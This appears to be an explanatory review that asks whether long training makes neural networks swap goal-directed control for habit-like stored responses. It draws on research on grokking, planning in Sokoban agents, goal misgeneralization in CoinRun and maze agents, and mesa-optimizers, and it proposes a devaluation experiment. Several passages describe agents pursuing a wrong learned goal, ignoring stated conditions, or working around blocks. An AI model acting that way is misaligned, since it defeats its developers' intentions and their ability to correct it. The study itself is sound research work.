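Character labelling is an artificial task, but Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) found in *Dual Process Learning* that one form of in-context learning also fades in language models, even though these models clearly still learn from examples after very long training. This form is the ability to infer a new word's part of speech from its context, as when a reader can tell that "wug" is an adjective in "the gluck is wug" without having seen either word before. To test for this in BERT-type language models, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the part of speech of real words from the model's internal activity. They then applied it to simple sentences in which random vectors replaced the noun and the adjective.

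The classifier's accuracy on the random words rose early in training and fell to chance by the end. The experimenters compared copies saved after different lengths of training. They saw a similar decline in Pythia-1.4B, a model that generates text.

In scrambled sentences such as "the happy is dog", a word's usual part of speech conflicts with its position. With more training, the model's activity on these sentences increasingly reflected the usual part of speech. In ordinary sentences, the benefit of context faded sooner for common words than for rare ones, as one would expect if the model stores more about each word with practice.

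These results concern what a classifier can read from the model, not what the model writes. As real words acquire structure, random vectors may also resemble them less, which would make the test harder for later copies of the model. In a small artificial task, Anand and colleagues preserved both strategies by repeatedly resetting the network's word representations for part of training. The network then used stored information for common words and context for rare ones.

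### Why the flexible answer comes first

Networks learn the flexible strategy even when stored answers do better in the end. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. In one of their tasks, a network sees coloured balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. It can use the general method of counting the colours so far, or it can memorise the training urns and work out which one the balls came from. Counting is simpler, but memorising is more accurate on the training urns.

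They express the balance in favour of memorising as

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - C$$

where $N$ is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ is how much more accurate memorising is on the training tasks, and $C$ is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ describe how quickly evidence builds up. Early in training $C$ dominates and the network uses the general method. The switch comes when $\eta$ reaches zero, at

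$$N^* = \left(\frac{C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for instance, doubling the complexity penalty would quadruple the training needed for the switch. With more urns, memorising becomes more complex and its advantage shrinks, so the time to the switch grows faster than the number of urns. If the advantage nearly vanishes, the switch may never happen. With three fitted constants, the model closely predicted the networks' answers across different numbers of tasks and lengths of training.

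Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, question whether there are two competing strategies. They trained kernel regression, a simpler learning method that can't develop new internal features or circuits, to infer a linear rule from a few examples. With more training data, it first learned the average of the training rules, then something close to the general solution, and finally the details needed to recognise each training rule. Its error on new rules therefore fell and then rose.

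On this account, the general solution is an incomplete version of the memorised one. Turnbull and Simon varied the number of training examples rather than the time spent on a fixed set, but their result resembles the loss of in-context learning. They also delayed memorisation in transformers by removing finer statistical detail from the training rules without changing the number of rules. These findings show that a network can shift from flexible to stored answers without the two controllers that most theories of habit assume. Competition may still occur in transformers, where Singh and colleagues saw the first layer change its role.

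### When longer training produces a general rule

Long training can also have the opposite effect. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described networks that memorised their training examples and did badly on new ones, then suddenly became accurate on them after much more training. They called this grokking. A common example is modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The network is trained on some of the possible sums and tested on the rest.

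Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the delay through weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The network minimises

$$L = L_{\text{error}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{error}}$ measures its mistakes and lack of confidence on the training examples, $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the overall size of its weights, and $\alpha$ here sets the strength of the penalty. Both memorising and the general rule give correct answers on the training examples. But the rule can be more efficient, meaning that it gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. If the network learns the rule more slowly, it memorises first, and the penalty then gradually favours the rule.

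Memorising needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, but the weights needed for the rule stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising takes one unit of weight per example and the rule takes 100 units in total. The rule then needs less weight only if there are more than 100 examples. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already learned the rule would go back to memorising if trained further on a small enough set of examples. They confirmed this in experiments and called it ungrokking. When the number of examples was near the threshold, they found that accuracy improved late and only partly, reaching 83 per cent in one case.

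Later work limits this account. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, proved that a simple model can show grokking without weight decay, because it learns a weak but reliable signal more slowly than it fits noise. Too much weight decay can prevent the model from ever reaching good accuracy. In modular addition, though, weight decay does seem to affect how long generalisation takes. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports experiments on an 84-by-90 grid of settings, in which the time to generalise was inversely proportional to the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay, so halving the weight decay at a fixed learning rate would roughly double that time.

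A network that has learned a general rule may lose it with further training. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, without weight decay, for far longer than usual. Its accuracy on new digits rose after about 100,000 steps, peaked at about a million and fell to around 50 per cent by 10 million, while its accuracy on the training digits remained perfect. With weight decay, the fall was smaller. A transformer trained on modular addition also lost its ability to generalise.

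These grokking experiments all followed networks throughout training, so they do test the effect of training length. The table compares their conditions with those of the character task.

| | Character labelling | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Learned first | Using the examples in the input | Memorised answers |
| Learned later | Stored labels | A general rule |
| Why the later solution wins | It fits the training task slightly better | It often needs smaller weights |
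| Effect of a moderate penalty on large weights | Slows or stops the change | Often speeds up the change |
| Effect of more items to memorise | More characters slow the change | More examples make the rule more likely to win |

A moderate penalty on large weights favours the more general solution in both cases, and so does having more items to memorise. Long training gives a slower solution time to develop, but whether that solution replaces the first one depends on the data and on what training penalises, so long training does not consistently push networks towards memorised answers.

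A network that has grokked modular addition applies the rule fixed in its weights whether or not a correct sum is worth anything. Grokking therefore isn't the reverse of habit formation, because a network can generalise well to new inputs without representing a goal.

### Planning in a game-playing agent

Internal search is a closer match to goal-directed control. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for internal search in a network that had learned to play Sokoban from reward. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. Looking ahead helps because a careless push can leave a box stuck and the puzzle unsolvable. The network had practised for 250 million moves and had no built-in planning procedure or model of the game.

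The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal activity, the direction from which the player would next enter each square of the grid and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The classifiers did much better with the internal activity than with the visible board alone. Together, their predictions often formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and in some puzzles the network replaced a route that wouldn't work with a longer one. The researchers could steer the network's behaviour by altering these internal plans.

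Bush and colleagues call the Sokoban agent model-free because it has no built-in model of the game, whereas habit researchers use the term for control by cached values. The agent fits the first definition but apparently not the second, so training by reward alone doesn't guarantee habitual control.

The Sokoban agent's plans appeared during training at about the same time as it began to benefit from extra computation before a move. The study followed this development but doesn't show whether planning would fade with much longer practice. Planning also has an advantage in Sokoban because a memorised sequence of moves is of little use in a new puzzle. An agent that practised one puzzle millions of times might not need to plan.

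The experimenters did not test whether the agent would stop pushing boxes towards a target that had been made worthless. Among these network studies, the simulation by Moskovitz and colleagues comes closest to a devaluation test, though its agents kept experiencing the new payoffs.

### Familiar solutions to altered problems

Language models sometimes give the usual solution to a well-known problem even when the problem has changed. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected versions of competition mathematics questions and famous puzzles with explicit changes that called for a different line of reasoning. For example, the boat in a river-crossing puzzle might be able to carry everyone at once. A model that still describes a series of trips is solving the familiar puzzle instead of the altered one.

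Jang and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length often overrode the conditions stated in a problem. They sorted the errors into three types: reading too much into the problem, treating a stated condition as a mistake, and taking in only part of the instructions.

These errors look like action slips, since a familiar cue brings out a practised response that no longer fits. But testing a model on altered problems can't by itself show whether longer training caused the errors. Researchers would need to give the same problems to copies of one model saved at different points in training, or vary how often the original puzzle appeared in training. A model that treats an altered condition as a typing error may also be making a reasonable guess about what the user meant.

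### When long training makes later learning harder

Another effect of long training is easy to confuse with habit because researchers also call it overtraining. In language modelling, the word usually means training a model on more text than is computationally efficient for its size. Jacob Springer and colleagues reported in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) that this can make a model worse at learning from later training. After the same further training to follow instructions, a small model first trained on 3 trillion tokens (pieces of text) scored over 2 per cent lower on several standard tests than a version first trained on 2.3 trillion.

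Springer and colleagues varied the length of training, so this is an effect of overtraining in their sense. They attribute it to weights becoming more sensitive to change, so that later adjustments do more damage to what the model already knows. Habit tests, by contrast, measure what an animal does before it has learned anything new about the response. How quickly a rat learns new tasks may therefore not predict whether it immediately stops pressing a lever for food that has made it ill.

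Game-playing agents can also become worse at learning. Schulz and Scheuber describe experiments by Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues in which agents that had overfitted to their early experience learned the rest of their task less well. This is a lasting loss of ability, but we can't tell from it whether the agents had stopped considering what their actions were worth.

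## Whether the animal result applies to long training runs of AI systems

Long training made some rats insensitive to the value of their food, but experimenters have mostly failed to get the same result in people. The animal evidence alone is therefore a weak basis for predictions about AI systems, and anyone who expects the same effect there needs a reason that applies to networks too. Theories in which habits save computation suggest one, with four premises:

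1. The network trains in a stable setting, where the same responses keep earning reward.
2. Working out the consequences of each action is costly.
3. A stored response costs less and earns the same reward.
4. Training favours the saving.

If all four hold, long training should replace goal pursuit with a cached policy.

### Varied tasks

Developers now train language-model agents on large numbers of generated tasks. *ToolVerse* (2026), for example, turns descriptions of software tools into working environments and builds long tasks from how data flows between the tools. An agent that rarely sees the same task twice gains little from memorising a sequence of actions, so the first premise looks false for this kind of training.

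But tasks that differ in most respects can still share the regularity that a stored response relies on. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), researchers trained a language model on generated computer-security tasks with four different reward schemes. Under all four, success on new tasks rose to between 87 and 90 per cent and then fell, while success on the training tasks stayed high. The agents apparently relied on features of the training tasks, even though a program kept generating new tasks.

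### What planning costs a network

A rat that stops to think loses time it could spend earning food. A network does the same amount of computation in each forward pass (the calculation that turns one input into one output), whether it uses a stored answer or carries out several steps of planning. The network in Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues' *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) applies three layers three times before every move, however easy the puzzle, so it would save no time within a pass by giving up planning.

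However, a fixed amount of computation also limits which methods a network can use. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a network that has to finish computing before it produces an output is implicitly penalized for using slow methods. A plan may need more sequential steps than one pass allows, while a stored response fits easily.

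Many systems can also spread their computation over several passes, for instance by writing out their reasoning before they answer. The reward determines whether they are penalized for this. According to *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), standard reinforcement learning usually rewards only the outcome, so a correct answer receives the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000. Such training gives a model no incentive to use fewer tokens.

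Other methods do penalise length, and *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three of them. One sets a maximum length during training. Another gives the model a target length and penalises it for missing the target in either direction. The third rewards correct answers for being shorter than the model's other answers to the same problem. The second premise is most plausible under rewards like these, but a model might shorten its reasoning by cutting repetition and still consider the consequences.

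### Whether more training means less search

Stored responses work as well as planning on some tasks but not others. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but the strongest programs for chess and Go search through possible moves. Hubinger and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of an environment with $N$ situations, each needing a completely different policy.

Training supplies $P$ units of optimisation, roughly in proportion to its length. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on making the network able to do $x$ units of search whenever it acts. The rest goes into tuning stored responses and has to be divided among the $N$ situations. The best choice of $x$ maximises

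$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $f'(x) = N$. The best amount of search therefore depends on how varied the environment is, and the length of training matters only if it is too short to allow that much search. The following figures assume, for illustration, that $f(x) = x^2$.

| Situations ($N$) | Training ($P$) | Search when acting ($x$) | Stored tuning per situation |
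|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 97.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 32 | 0 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 50 | 75 |

Longer training never reduces search in this model, which counts against the idea that practice makes a network stop planning. But longer training does add stored tuning, and the second row has far more stored tuning than search. The model doesn't predict which would control behaviour if the two disagreed. It also puts no penalty on search when the network acts. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on time to shift work from search to stored heuristics.

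### Whether training favours the saving

Taufeeque and colleagues' network lost 0.1 points for every move and earned 10 for finishing a puzzle. Despite the penalty, it often walked in circles before making a move it couldn't undo. Its plans improved faster during these circles than at other times, and forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. The circles therefore seem to give the network time to plan. It loses only 0.6 points by taking six extra steps, which is worthwhile if they prevent a mistake that makes the puzzle unsolvable.

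Taufeeque and colleagues also measured how much forced waiting helped at different stages of training. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps, and it grew a little more until about 200 million. It then stayed level on hard puzzles but slowly declined on medium ones. This roughly fits habit formation, since a practised network would have less need to plan on easier puzzles. The researchers suggest instead that the network became better at using extra computation when needed. If so, forced waiting helped less because the network was already taking the time it needed.

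The security agents provide better evidence that rewarding speed encourages stored responses. A bonus for finishing in fewer rounds lowered their success on new tasks by 8 percentage points at the end of training. Agents trained with the bonus often tried familiar moves before seeing any evidence that those moves would work. But the researchers never changed the value of success, so the result doesn't show insensitivity to devaluation.

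Reward training can also make a model less inclined to repeat itself. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave language models a list of earlier choices and their rewards, then asked for the next choice. A small model nearly always picked the option that appeared most often, even if its rewards had been low. A larger model mostly avoided this error but kept choosing the best option it had tried so far instead of exploring others. Reinforcement learning made the models explore more. But the small model was copying choices it had just read, so its error doesn't show what long training does.

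### One network without two controllers

A network trained as a single system need not have separate parts for goal-directed and habitual control, as a rat's brain does, so there may be no separate habitual controller to take over. The Sokoban network is neither clearly goal-directed nor clearly habitual. Its internal activity predicts box movements up to 50 steps ahead, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no evidence that it compares several plans and picks the best.

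The argument can still hold despite this objection, because one set of weights can store both a tendency and information about a goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always at or near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere after training, the networks often went to the corner anyway.

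*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the internal activity of one of these networks. Eleven of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the cheese's current location. The researchers replaced the activity in those channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. This changed the network's preferred move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split in 40 per cent of mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. The network used information about the cheese's current location, but sometimes still headed for its old location in the corner.

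One objection to the argument is that a network may still represent the goal after long training, as overtrained rats apparently can, in which case training hasn't removed its ability to pursue goals. But its behaviour depends on whether it uses that information. Schmied and colleagues' models reasoned correctly 87 per cent of the time, but in 64 per cent of those cases they chose the option that had done best so far instead of following their reasoning. The argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that long training may make a network rely on stored responses in familiar settings while leaving it able to pursue goals in others.

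### Why it matters for learned goals

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because someone designed it to, but it doesn't search for ways to keep the water in. Training might similarly produce a network of useful stored responses with no objective of its own, or it might produce one that does search, which they call a mesa-optimizer. A mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the reward its developers used, because training selects for behaviour and not for the objective behind it.

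If long training turned search into stored responses, it would reduce this risk, but goals can also be stored. A child who dislikes pain doesn't have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly lower its chances of having children twenty years later. Natural selection has in effect replaced that calculation with a simpler goal, avoiding pain. A network could likewise search for ways to achieve a stored substitute for the reward. This works only if the substitute and the reward are reliably linked, which is the stability premise again. A penalty on time could therefore make a network less likely to search, but make a network that does search more likely to have the wrong goal.

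### The CoinRun agent

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned reward. The layout varied between levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, so most of the trained agent's successes may have been accidental.

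The agent may have stored a response, such as "go right and jump over whatever is in the way", or it may have been pursuing the wrong goal, such as reaching the right-hand end. Both explanations predict that it will run past the coin. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it reached the wall. This counts against the wall being its goal, but both a stored tendency to go right and a goal of getting as far right as possible predict this result.

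Langosco and colleagues call behaviour goal-directed if it is more likely to come from an agent maximising some reward than from an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed. But the test uses only behaviour, so an agent with a good stored move for every square would also pass. Langosco and colleagues do not claim that their agents were mesa-optimizers. A better test for CoinRun would use a barrier, unlike any in training, that the agent could pass only by first going left. An agent with a stored tendency to go right should get stuck, while one with the goal of reaching the end should take the detour.

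Other agents look more goal-directed. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes that changed every time, then gave them pairs of shapes to choose between. A single ranking of the shapes for each agent was about 90 per cent accurate in predicting which of two shapes it would reach more often. A fixed sequence of movements can't explain this. But the agents could have stored a value for each colour and shape, much like a cached value, and Brown and Young didn't run a devaluation test. Agents retrained on a second shape also stayed drawn to features of the first, but they hadn't met the first shape during retraining, so they couldn't have learned that it was no longer rewarded.

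Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal is more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its skills to cause very bad outcomes. If someone blocks its route, it may find another. A stored response is less adaptable, so blocking it is more likely to work, but it is dangerous because it may continue after people have changed what they want. An agent that has always deleted old files might keep deleting them after learning that someone needs them.

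More varied training can correct either problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere.

However, a small amount of variety doesn't always help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) used three maze games in which the true goal and a substitute required different behaviour in only some levels. With standard training, agents in two of the games kept pursuing the substitute until about 10 per cent of levels were of this kind. If only 1 per cent are, an agent that ignores the true goal loses at most 1 per cent of the maximum reward, so training puts little pressure on it to change. In the remaining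 game, much longer training made agents slightly more likely to pursue the true goal, the opposite of what we would expect if practice made them less sensitive to it.

### A devaluation experiment for machines

None of these experiments makes a reward worthless and then tests the agent before it can relearn. Schulz and Scheuber proposed an experiment that would. They designed it to compare weak goal-directed control with excessively strong habits as explanations of compulsive behaviour, but it would also test the effect of long training.

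The experimenters would train two identical copies of an agent to respond to cues for reward, one briefly and the other at length. They would then devalue an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling both copies that the outcome is now worthless, and test the copies without feedback. They would also check whether each copy has learned which response earns which outcome, and would silence the internal pathway that links the cue directly to the response.

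If habits cause an agent to ignore devaluation, it should do so only after long training. It should still predict correctly which outcome each response produces, and silencing the habitual pathway should restore its sensitivity to the outcome's value. If weak goal-directed control is the cause, the agent should ignore devaluation after both brief and long training and predict outcomes poorly, and silencing the habitual pathway shouldn't restore its sensitivity.

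### Working the design on a simple agent

Suppose that one button, lit blue, earns a coin and another, lit yellow, earns a gem. Each is worth 1, and waiting earns 0.3. The agent presses a lit button with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(V + H - 0.3)}}$$

where $V$ is what it expects the press to be worth and $H$ is the strength of a direct link from the light to the press. Each press closes 0.001 of the gap between $H$ and 1. One copy trains for 100 trials per button and another for 2,000, the range of training lengths in Moskovitz and colleagues' simulations. $H$ is then about 0.10 in the first copy and 0.86 in the second.

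The experimenters now make coins worthless and test the agents without letting them learn any further. The table gives the probability that an agent presses the coin button. The first agent works as described. The second has no direct link and doesn't know which button earns which reward, so it expects both buttons to be worth the average, 0.5. The third has no direct link either, but it has learned to want the flash of light that comes with each coin, and it values the flash at 1.

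| Agent | Brief training | Long training | Long training, link silenced | Knows what each button earns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms a habit | 11% | Over 99% | 5% | Yes |
| Poor outcome knowledge | 88% | 88% | 88% | No |
| Wants the flash | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Yes |

After long training, all three agents usually press for the worthless coin, so the other columns are needed to tell them apart. The first two rows match Schulz and Scheuber's predictions. The third row is an agent with a wrong goal of the kind the CoinRun agent may have had, which Schulz and Scheuber's design doesn't include. To detect it, the experimenters would have to devalue the flash as well.

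With its link silenced, the first agent still presses the gem button more than 99 per cent of the time, so silencing removed the habit without damaging the agent more generally. Passing the test after brief training wouldn't prove that the agent plans, because the successor representation that Carvalho and colleagues describe is also sensitive to changes in reward.

The experimenters would also need to check that the devaluation had worked. In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), researchers distorted the rewards of some agents during training and then removed the distortion. Some agents kept avoiding things that were no longer harmful, because avoidance still worked and they never encountered the evidence that would have changed their behaviour. Offering the simple agent free coins and gems would show whether it had learned that the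 coin had lost value, much as a consumption test does with rats.

### What the experiment could miss

A language model has read about habits, and perhaps about overtrained rats, so it might keep responding after long training because such descriptions usually end that way. To test for this, Schulz and Scheuber would ask models from other developers to predict the behavioural results from the material the agent had read. If those models predict the habit pattern, seeing it in the agent would not be good evidence of a habit. Schulz and Scheuber would also describe the training history to an untrained copy of the agent. If the copy behaved like the trained agent, a description alone could explain the result. But the copy might behave differently only because it can't use a long description, so they would first have to check that it can.

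The results of silencing are harder to explain as imitation, because silencing changes the network but not the text it reads. The method works only if researchers can find a pathway from cue to response and separate it from the network's knowledge of outcomes. In the simple agent, setting $H$ to zero silences this pathway. In most current networks the pathway and the knowledge of outcomes are entangled, so Schulz and Scheuber expect many such tests to be incomplete.

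Long training can also change a network in ways unrelated to habit, such as making it worse at learning. A copy trained for just as long on unrelated material would help control for this. Nobody has yet run the experiment. A small agent that learns only by trial and error would be a good first subject, because it has not been trained on text about habits and researchers can trace more of what happens inside it.
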